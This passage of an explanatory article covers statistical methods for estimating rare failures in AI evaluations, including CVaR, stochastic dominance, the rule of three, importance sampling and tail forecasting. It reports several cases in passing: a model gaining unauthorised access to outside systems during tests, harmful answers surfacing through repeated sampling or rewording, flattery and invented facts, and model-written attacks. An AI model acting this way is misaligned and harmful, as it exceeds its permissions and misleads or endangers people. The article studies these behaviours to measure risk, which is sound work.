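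METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios reflect both differences between the tasks and errors in the extrapolation, so they are only a rough guide to how much reliability drops in real work.

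Many uses need much more than 80 percent reliability. Extending the fitted curves to 99 percent gives a horizon of about 7 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5 and 45 seconds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Neither number is credible, because both depend almost entirely on the curves' slopes, which are uncertain. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

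## Does looking at the worst runs change which system looks safer?

A tester who worries about rare failures can average only the worst results, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). For pass/fail scores, this gives no information beyond the mean. If a system fails 5 percent of its attempts, failures make up a quarter of the worst fifth of its results. With a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0, that fifth averages 0.75, as it does for every system with a 5 percent failure rate. If the failure rate is 20 percent or more, the worst fifth contains only failures and averages 0.

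CVaR does separate Systems A, B and C if the tester applies it to per-task success rates instead of single results. The average success rate on the worst fifth of tasks is 0.8 for System A, 0 for System B and 0.5 for System C. Measuring these rates accurately takes many runs per task, though. With five runs per task, System A's rate on the worst fifth would appear to be about 0.54, because the tester would be selecting tasks on which the system happened to be unlucky.

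When an evaluation gives partial credit, a run can score between a fail and a full pass, so two systems with the same mean score can have different worst runs.

### A data-collection test with built-in faults

Zhang and colleagues compared models by their worst runs on ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which models collect and clean records from a simulated trade-data service. The seed fixes the data and the faults, so the tester knows the correct answer for every run.

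The comparison uses five tasks with 25 to 60 records each. The service returns duplicates in the first task, refuses a request after receiving too many in the second, and reports a server error in the third. In the fourth, the contents of the pages change between requests, and the fifth mixes refusals with duplicates. Eight models attempted each task with ten seeds, for a total of 50 runs per model. The models had to do every step themselves, without the scaffold that had made all their results identical.

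The score, called F1, combines precision (*P*), the share of submitted records that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of the correct records that the model submitted:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A run that submits two thirds of the records and no incorrect ones scores 0.8. Zhang and colleagues list the score of every run, so readers can calculate the figures they don't report.

| | Mean | Worst run | CVaR (worst fifth) | Runs scoring at least 0.9 |
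|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.974 | 0.824 | 0.869 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.943 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.000 | 0.720 | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.000 | 0.320 | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.610 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have almost the same mean. Haiku 4.5 looks safer by its worst run and by CVaR, but GPT-5 reaches 0.9 more often. At a threshold of 0.5, Haiku 4.5 is ahead, with 100 percent of its runs reaching the threshold compared with 98 percent of GPT-5's.

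Which model is safer depends on how serious each kind of failure is. All 20 of Haiku 4.5's runs on the changing pages and the mixed faults left out about a third of the records. GPT-5 submitted 13 incomplete files and had one run that scored zero. If a clerk needs an hour to complete an incomplete file, GPT-5's failures take less time to deal with unless the zero takes more than seven hours. It might well take less, because people notice an empty file immediately but may use a tidy file with a third of its records missing.

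The worst run alone is a crude measure, because it gives GPT-5, whose mean score is 0.930, the same score as two models that never submitted a usable file.

### One run decides the comparison

The whole difference in risk between GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 comes from one run. GPT-5's worst ten runs consist of one zero and nine scores of 0.8. The zero came from the mixed-fault task, where GPT-5's other imperfect runs all scored 0.81. If that run had also scored 0.81, GPT-5's CVaR would have risen from 0.72 to 0.801, against 0.799 for Haiku 4.5. Its standard deviation over the 50 runs would have fallen from 0.16 to 0.09, the same as Haiku 4.5's.

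If one run in 50 scores zero, the true rate of zeros could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 10 percent. Haiku 4.5 may have the same problem, since a model that collapses in 2 percent of runs has a 36 percent chance of completing 50 runs without a collapse.

The two models also ran under different settings, with Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 and GPT-5, which doesn't accept a temperature setting, at its provider's default. Haiku 4.5 got the same score in all ten mixed-fault runs, possibly in part because of its temperature setting. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that tests that always take the most likely token can substantially underestimate how often attacks on a model succeed when the software samples at random. The underestimate tended to be larger for more capable models. A company that runs Haiku 4.5 at a higher temperature can't assume that its worst run will still be 0.787.

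### The worst run gets worse with more testing

The pass@k formula also gives the chance of seeing a failure at least once in *k* independent runs, if the failure's probability replaces the success rate. A failure with a probability of 2 percent has an 18 percent chance of appearing in 10 runs and a 64 percent chance in 50. Adding runs can lower the minimum score but can't raise it, so the system with more runs tends to look worse. The table shows what happens on average to a system that scores 0.9 in 98 percent of runs and 0 in the rest.

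| Number of runs | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one zero | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| Worst run, on average | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CVaR of the worst fifth, on average | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

CVaR doesn't drift in this way because it always averages the same worst fraction of runs, but any one estimate can still be far off. In 82 percent of ten-run tests, this system would never fail and its measured CVaR would be 0.9.

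The choice of tasks matters as much as the number of runs. In a benchmark of five tasks with equal numbers of runs, the worst fifth of runs can be exactly the runs on the hardest task. Haiku 4.5's worst ten runs are its ten attempts at the changing pages, so its CVaR of 0.799 is its mean on that task. Claude Sonnet 4.6's CVaR is also its mean on the changing pages, and Claude Fable 5's is its mean on the mixed faults. For these three models, a list of mean scores by task would have given the same information as CVaR.

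Zhang and colleagues left out a sixth task, on which Haiku 4.5 scored zero in eight of ten runs. This was reasonable because the task required 750 records and the models weren't allowed enough output to submit them all. But if they had kept it, Haiku 4.5's worst run would have been zero too. An easy test can have the opposite effect and show no tail. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues exposed three models to increasingly frequent faults. The gap between the mean and the worst run grew from zero without faults to between 0.12 and 0.21 at the highest fault rate.

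A worst-run figure also depends on how runs are scored. The benchmark's original scorer checked the form of a submission but not its contents. It gave 0.65 to an empty file and 0.99 to a file of invented records, so a worthless run could have looked acceptable.

### A failure with a findable cause

GPT-4o solved the duplicates task in four of ten runs and scored zero in the other six. These results suggest a success rate of about 40 percent, with chance largely deciding each run. Zhang and colleagues ran the task 30 more times and read the full record of each run. The model solved it in 14 of those runs.

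GPT-4o began all 30 runs by asking for page 0, but the service numbers its pages from 1. The service rejected the request with an error that carried the same "retry" flag as a temporary fault. In the 14 successful runs, the model tried page 1 after three or four rejections and then did everything else correctly. In the 16 failures, it repeated the same request four to nine times, gave up and submitted an empty file with a note that it couldn't fetch the data.

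So the failures have nothing to do with duplicates, which the task is meant to test. The cause also suggests an easy fix, such as telling the model where the page numbers start or removing the misleading flag. If the fix eliminated all six failures and changed nothing else, GPT-4o's mean would rise from 0.805 to 0.925 and its CVaR from 0.32 to 0.80, making it level with Haiku 4.5 on both.

Chance still plays a part, because nobody has explained why the model tried page 1 in some runs and not in others. But a developer can prevent the failure without knowing why. The six runs that scored zero were also less harmful than their score suggests, since the model reported that it had no data.

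### Comparing every worst fraction at once

Whether GPT-5 or Haiku 4.5 looks safer depends on what share of the worst runs is counted. Haiku 4.5 is ahead by 0.80 to 0.72 over the worst fifth of runs, but GPT-5 is ahead by 0.86 to 0.85 over the worst half. A tester who sets the share after seeing the results can therefore determine which system looks safer.

Stochastic dominance avoids this choice by comparing whole distributions. System X has first-order dominance over System Y if, for every threshold, X is at least as likely as Y to reach it. X is then the better choice for anyone who prefers higher scores. X has second-order dominance if the average of its worst results is at least as high as Y's, whatever fraction of results is counted. This means comparing CVaR at every fraction up to 100 percent, where CVaR equals the mean. X is then the better choice for anyone who prefers higher scores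 and dislikes risk.

First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, but not the reverse. Fund 1, which returned 4, 6 or 8 percent, second-order dominates Fund 2, which returned −24, 6 or 36 percent. It doesn't first-order dominate Fund 2, because only Fund 2 can return 36 percent and some investors might want that chance.

On the 50 ComtradeBench runs, Claude Fable 5 has first-order dominance over each of the other seven models. No attitude to risk would justify choosing another model on these results, but Claude Fable 5 already ranked first by mean score. Neither GPT-5 nor Haiku 4.5 dominates the other in either sense. Dominance often leaves such pairs undecided, which reflects the evidence fairly but doesn't help someone who has to pick one.

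Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, turned second-order dominance into a method for ranking language models. They object to the common practice of judging a system by its mean and standard deviation, because this can favour a system that is never better than the alternative. Suppose System X always scores 50, while System Y scores 50 nine times in ten and 100 otherwise. Y is never worse than X, and it has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 15. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean gives 40 for Y and 50 for X, because Y's high scores increase its standard deviation. Subtracting the average shortfall below the mean, which is 4.5 for Y, gives 50.5 and keeps the right order. CVaR and several other measures that consider only the bad side also keep the right order.

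Because real distributions usually cross somewhere, Nitsure and colleagues measure how far each pair of systems is from full dominance. They add up each system's results from the worst upwards and compare the two running totals. The violation ratio is the share of the squared gap between the totals that contradicts the claimed order, from 0 for full dominance to 1 for the reverse. For the claim that Haiku 4.5 dominates GPT-5, the ratio is about 0.19, so Haiku 4.5 would rank higher. But that ranking depends on a single failure, even though the method uses the whole distribution. If GPT-5's one zero had been 0.81, GPT-5 would rank higher, with a ratio of almost 0.

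### Do tail-based rankings differ from the usual ones?

Nitsure and colleagues tested the method on 12 older language models. Each model answered 5,000 instructions. The researchers scored each answer against reference answers using eight automatic measures, then combined the eight scores into one. Flan-T5 ranked fifth or sixth by mean win rate, depending on how they combined the measures, but last by second-order dominance. They conclude that win rates are a risky way to rank models.

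This is a good argument against win rates but a weaker one against means. A win rate ignores the size of each win or loss. Suppose one system scores 60 on nine tasks and 0 on a tenth, while another scores 59 on all ten. The first wins nine of the ten comparisons, but its mean is 54 and the second's is 59, so comparing means reveals the problem without a tail measure. First-order dominance also placed Flan-T5 11th on the combined score, so most of its fall doesn't depend on giving extra weight to the worst answers.

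In a second test, five models each completed about 20,000 prompts ten times, and a classifier rated how toxic the completions were. On all prompts combined, first-order and second-order dominance ranked the models in the same order. Using the standard deviation changed some rankings. On a measure of identity-based attacks, for example, the mean minus the standard deviation ranked Llama 2 7B first and MPT 30B second, while the tail-based measures ranked MPT 30B first and Llama 2 7B second.

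Later work has mostly used CVaR itself, as Zhang and colleagues do. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing candidate models by tail risk over a stated distribution of prompts, since the same model can have a different tail for different users. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) found no evidence that the shape of the tail adds information when models have equal means and CVaRs.

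### A case where the mean gives nearly the whole order

The strongest claim for CVaR comes from a test of social harm. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 11 models 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three other models or versions of the same ones (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) graded each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The four grades, *h*₁ to *h*₄, combine into a harm score

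$$L = -\ln\big[(1-h_1)(1-h_2)(1-h_3)(1-h_4)\big].$$

The score is 0 for a harmless answer and grows without limit as any grade approaches 1. A grade of 0.9 adds 2.3, and one of 0.99 adds 4.6. Abhishek and colleagues compare each model's mean score with its CVaR over the worst 5 percent of prompts (about 45). The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| | Mean harm score | CVaR (worst 5%) | Share of the mean from the worst 5% |
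|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.90 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.74 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 | 20% |
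| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

No pair of models in the table supports the abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can show "more than twofold differences in tail exposure". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have similar means, but their CVaRs differ by only 8 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro have a twofold difference in CVaR, but their means differ almost threefold. The means vary more than the CVaRs in relative terms, with the highest mean about 14 times the lowest and the highest CVaR 5 times the lowest.

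Ranking the models by mean and by CVaR gives the same order, except that two neighbours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, swap places (rank correlation 0.99). That swap could easily be chance, because the 95 percent intervals for their CVaRs overlap (3.30 to 4.25 and 3.15 to 3.83). The models gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat rank seventh and eighth by both measures, although Abhishek and colleagues present them as an example of a decision that changes when CVaR replaces the mean.

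Replacing the mean with CVaR reverses the order of one pair of models out of 55. The choice of graders mattered more. Removing either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader reverses three pairs, though removing GPT-5.1 reverses none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the models tested, so they graded their own answers.

The last column helps explain why the mean works so well here. The harm score rises steeply for bad answers, so the worst 5 percent of prompts account for 19 to 54 percent of the mean, depending on the model. An average of such a score already gives a lot of weight to the worst answers, unlike an average of pass/fail results.

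Abhishek and colleagues suggest excluding any model whose CVaR exceeds a fixed limit. This could be useful where someone knows how much harm a given score represents, but the researchers describe the score as suitable for ordering, not as a measure of real-world harm. A limit on the mean would exclude almost the same models. The two rules can exclude different models only if the CVaR limit is between 3.50 and 3.78.

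Each model answered each prompt only once, so the tail mixes prompts that a model regularly handles badly with answers that were unlucky. If many of the worst 45 answers were bad luck, a second test would produce a different worst 45. A model can also get low harm scores by refusing to answer.

### When the worst runs add information

In both ComtradeBench and SHARP, CVaR changed the order of models only where their means were almost equal. This is partly because both tests include a wide range of models, and a model that is much weaker on average usually has a worse tail too. A buyer is more likely to be choosing among a few models with similar means, so the tail could matter more often than these rankings suggest.

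CVaR makes rare failures easier to see, but it doesn't provide more evidence about them. If all of a system's failures fall within the worst fifth of runs, each one lowers CVaR five times as much as it lowers the mean. Compared with a score of 0.81, GPT-5's zero lowered its mean by 0.016 points and its CVaR by 0.081 points. A chance difference of one failure also has five times the effect. CVaR removes the variation among the good runs, which can otherwise hide a difference in failures. GPT-5's six perfect runs on the mixed faults, for example, raised its mean enough to hide the zero.

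A tail measure is therefore most informative when scores distinguish a small failure from a serious one, the systems have similar means, and the tail contains enough failures that one more or fewer wouldn't change the result. The last condition can require many runs. A system that fails 2 percent of the time would average ten failures in 500 runs, but each model had only 50 runs on ComtradeBench. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs would have had a 0.5 percent chance of appearing in a model's 50 runs.

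## How can outcomes too rare to show up in a test be estimated?

A test without failures puts an upper limit on how often failures happen. One example is Claude Haiku 4.5's 50 runs on ComtradeBench, none of which scored zero.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails 1 percent of the time and its runs are independent. The chance that 300 runs all succeed is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and a higher failure rate would make it lower still. A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 percent. For *n* clean runs, the limit is approximately

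$$\text{highest plausible failure rate} = \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from setting the chance of a clean test, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 0.05, whose natural logarithm is about −3. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming to have had no deaths or complications. They state the rule for samples of more than 30.

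| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 |

The limit is deliberately pessimistic, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using it to compare options or to combine risks. A system with 300 clean runs gets a limit ten times as high as one with 3,000, even if the only difference is the size of the test. If a tester checks the same 300 runs for ten kinds of failure and finds none, adding the ten limits gives 10 percent. But the runs contained no failure of any kind, so the limit for all ten together is still 1 percent.

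A Bayesian analysis can give an estimate instead of a limit. The tester starts with a distribution of plausible failure rates, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends basing the prior on all the available evidence, partly because priors meant to contain no information can give different estimates. After 300 clean runs, for example, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average failure rate of 0.33 percent, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.17 percent. For an AI system, the evidence might come from an earlier version, but that helps only if the two versions fail in similar ways.

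All of these calculations assume that the test runs resemble later use. If a tester runs System B 300 times on a task that it always solves, the absence of failures provides no evidence about the 20 tasks that it always fails.

The tester also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before trusting a report of none. The same problem arises with AI systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of Claude's test runs for cases where the model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The search found three incidents but missed a group of records that contained a fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million records found no others of similar or greater severity.

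Four incidents in 481 million records is about one in 120 million, but this isn't a useful failure rate because all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. In those tests, Claude had been told it had no internet access, but it was given access by mistake. The failure rate must have been far higher under those conditions and may have been far lower elsewhere.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

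A more direct way to find rare outcomes is to repeat the same request many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, with five small open models and 313 requests that a safe model should refuse. The requests didn't use tricks to get around the models' safety training. Each model answered every request once at temperature 0, then 10,000 times at temperature 1. Another model graded the answers for harm.

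| | Requests with a harmful answer in one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is the same measure as pass@k, with a harmful answer counted as the success. Repetition also changed the order of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which tied on the first test. Angell and colleagues found that with more attempts, Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but this changed after 1,000 attempts per request.

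The increase from the first column to the second isn't entirely due to repetition, because the temperature changed as well. In the last column, a request that produced one harmful answer in 10,000 counts the same as one that produced thousands.

Grading errors are a more serious concern. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would get at least one false alarm in 10,000 attempts. For Olmo-3-7B, the grader flagged at least one answer as harmful on only 17.9 percent of requests. Even if all of those flags were false alarms, the grader's error rate would be only about one in 50,000. If the grader is equally accurate for the other models, false alarms can't explain most of their results. But its accuracy may differ between models, because they word their refusals differently.

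### Estimating a rare probability with fewer attempts

Finding one harmful answer shows that a model can produce one, but measuring how often it does takes many more attempts. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a million attempts will contain about 100 harmful answers, give or take about 10, so the standard error is 10 percent of the rate. For a rate of one in a million, the same precision takes 100 million attempts.

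Importance sampling, the method that Angell and colleagues use, reduces this number. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration. If *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the sampled answers, the estimate for the original model is

$$\text{estimated probability} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *x*, *q*(*x*) is the probability that the altered version does, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The tester can calculate both probabilities because a language model assigns a probability to every token.

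Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer with a probability of 0.0001, and the altered version gives it half the time. Each appearance then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 instead of 1. In 500 samples from the altered version, the answer appears about 250 times, for a total of about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct probability. The standard error is about 4.5 percent of that figure. Reaching the same precision with the original model would take about five million samples.

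In practice, the savings are much smaller, because a model can word a harmful answer in many ways and the ratio *p*/*q* is different for each. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their method also needed fewer samples to measure how often models flattered the user or made up facts when answering questions that weren't harmful in themselves. The advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

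The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered version can produce every harmful answer that the original can, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the original model has two harmful answers, each with a probability of 0.00005, and the altered version gives the first answer half the time but the second only once in 100,000 samples. In 99.5 percent of tests with 500 samples, the second answer never appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the rest, one appearance of the second answer counts as 0.00005/0.00001 = 5, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. Most testers would therefore underestimate the risk and see no sign of the error in their data.

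Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request. They left out requests where none of those samples contained a harmful answer, which was about 82 percent of requests for Olmo-3-7B. The check therefore supports the method for probabilities down to roughly one in 10,000, but not for the much lower estimates the paper also reports, such as 5 in a trillion.

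*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer version of importance sampling on events whose probabilities can be established independently, such as the appearance of a particular token. Some of these events were as rare as one in a billion. For token events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with the preparation of the altered model included. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, it doesn't need examples of the rare behaviour to start from.

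Its estimates are still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller of the two models, the error for these very rare events stayed within a factor of about 16 in 95 percent of repeated estimates. That may be enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not to compare two similar systems. Both models were small, and the probability of a harmful action spread over hundreds of steps is harder to estimate than that of a single token.

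The best method can depend on whether overestimates or underestimates do more harm, and for catastrophic failures underestimates are usually worse. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating how often random inputs lead a small model to produce a particular next token. Some methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because their search had found no input that produced them. Among the other methods, one that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates carried a much larger penalty, while a less biased one usually did better when the penalties were about equal.

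Angell and colleagues' method needs access to the model's parameters, so an outside tester who can only send requests to a company's model can't use it.

A tester who can restart a system from a chosen step can also save attempts by repeating the steps that most affect the average of the worst runs, instead of always running the whole task. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a workflow where a language model reviewed answers to financial questions in six calls. It reduced the mean squared error of the estimated average by a factor of 2.4 to 3.4 at the same cost. The tester chooses the steps using a short pilot test, which may miss a rare outcome. To guard against this, the method allocates half of the sampling according to how often the system reaches each step.

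### From one wording to requests nobody has tested

Wording can change individual answers even when the average score stays the same, and it has a much larger effect on rare harmful answers. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent.

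That example compares the original with the highest of 25 estimates, so luck could account for part of the gap. To check, Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary samples for each of 100 requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11 percent with the original wording to 61 percent with the worst rewording. It rose from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4 and from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is clearly real, but some of the rewordings leave out part of the original request, so wording may not explain all of it.

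A probability for one wording therefore reveals little about what will happen when many people ask in their own words. Angell and colleagues forecast the worst case among new requests from the ones they tested. If *F*(τ) is the share of tested requests whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, then

$$\text{chance that at least one of } n \text{ new requests exceeds } \tau = 1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

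For example, if 1 percent of tested requests have a probability above τ, 100 new requests have a 63 percent chance of including at least one above τ.

The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy. Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30 percent of the 7,725 rewordings to the evaluation set and treated the rest as "unseen" requests. Each request had 25 rewordings, so almost all requests had some in both sets, and the forecasts only had to cover new wordings of familiar requests. The method also can't predict a result worse than the worst one in the evaluation set. If no tested request exceeds τ, *F*(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero, even for a billion new requests.

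### Extending the tail beyond the data

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to go beyond the worst tested request. They estimate each request's elicitation probability, meaning the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, and look at how the highest values grow as the number of requests increases. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches, they assume that for large *n*

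$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-c}.$$

Jones and colleagues get *C* and *c* by fitting a straight line to transformed values for the ten highest-risk requests in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample approach one of three standard patterns. They transform the probabilities and assume that the highest resulting values follow one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution.

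In this example, every tenfold increase in the number of requests halves −log *Q*:

| Number of requests | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest request | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |

A tester who sent each of 1,000 requests once would probably see nothing wrong. But the increase in the riskiest request's success rate between a set of 100 requests and a set of 1,000 is enough to predict that the riskiest of 100,000 requests will succeed one time in ten.

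The forecast depends on three main assumptions. Later requests must come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which fails if attackers adapt to the model. The tail must already follow its limiting pattern within the range of the test. And the ten highest values must be typical, since an unusual one can tilt the line. With ten points, the slope could easily be off by a third, which in the example would change the forecast for 100,000 requests from 10 percent to anywhere between about 3 and 23 percent.

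Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast results for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Over a wider range of settings, the figure was 72 percent, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both numbers cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was below 2 percentage points, so most of the large misses must have involved very small probabilities. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed values.

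In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other harmful answers. Importance sampling could provide better probabilities for the same forecasts. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50 percent.

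This is good evidence that the tail can be predictable over two or three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether the pattern holds that far.

### How small samples create false tails

Zhou found no evidence that the shape of the tail adds information beyond the mean and CVaR, but also showed how easily a test can make it appear to. The study summarised the shape with a tail index, which is 0 if extreme results become exponentially rarer, positive if very extreme results are more common than that, and negative if the results have a fixed limit.

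In a first test with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared how toxic one model's answers were with and without random noise added to its input. The tail index differed by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard check. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

The standard error explains what happened. The index depends only on the most extreme results, in this case the top 5 percent, so the first test had only 100 usable results for each version. For two versions with *n* such results each and a tail index of about ξ, the standard error of the difference is

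$$(1+\xi)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

For the first test, this comes to about 0.26, so a difference of 0.28 was not unusual. For the larger test, with about 1,500 extreme results per version, it is about 0.07. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 requires at least 1,570 extreme results per model, or 31,400 prompts, even when the index is close to zero.

Zhou found two other false signals. First, the toxicity scores couldn't exceed 1, so the most toxic answers piled up just below that limit. This produced an apparent index of 0.9 to 1.2 for the four models in the main comparison. After a transformation that removed the limit, the index was close to zero or slightly negative. Second, one pair of models seemed to have different tails when Zhou counted the top 3 percent of results as extreme, but not with any of the four other cut-offs.

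These results don't refute the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, who assumed a shape instead of estimating it and checked their predictions against held-out requests. But a forecast from ten extreme results has the same basic weakness, so it needs that kind of check before anyone relies on it.

### When the rare outcome is a success

A harmful answer is a success for someone who wants dangerous information. Success also signals danger in tests of dangerous capabilities, which measure whether a system could, for example, break into a protected computer network. A higher score on these tests means greater risk, so the rare run that matters most is the one where the system performs best.

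Suppose two systems, F and G, each average 2 percent on 50 such tasks. F always solves one task and never solves the others, while G has a 2 percent chance of solving each task on every attempt.

| Attempts per task | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that System F solves at least once | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Tasks that System G solves at least once, on average | 2% | 18% | 87% |

With 100 attempts per task, System F still solves one task and System G solves about 43. System G's inconsistency would make it useless for customer service, but it also makes System G more dangerous than System F if an attacker can easily retry and recognise a success. System F could still be the greater threat if the one task it solves is the most harmful, since even an unskilled attacker would succeed on the first try.

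A failed attempt can also prevent further attempts. Suppose each of System G's attempts at a task has a 2 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The chance of a success before the account closes is then at most 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 17 percent, however many attempts the attacker plans. Monitoring that stops repeated attempts can therefore greatly reduce the danger, although an attacker with many accounts or a copy of an open model can keep trying.

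The rule of three is less reassuring when attackers can retry. If a tester sees no success in 100 attempts, the success rate could still be about 3 percent, and an attacker who also makes 100 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To say with 95 percent confidence that the attacker's chance is at most 5 percent, the tester needs about 5,800 attempts without a success, or about 58 times as many as the attacker makes.

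When a model writes attacks on a fixed budget, the number of attempts can matter more than the quality of each one. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between two models for this task. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better attacks than Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same number of tries, but Haiku was cheaper, and the best attack from ten times as many Haiku tries was more effective. Across 223 comparisons, choosing by forecast gave the better model 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two options differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

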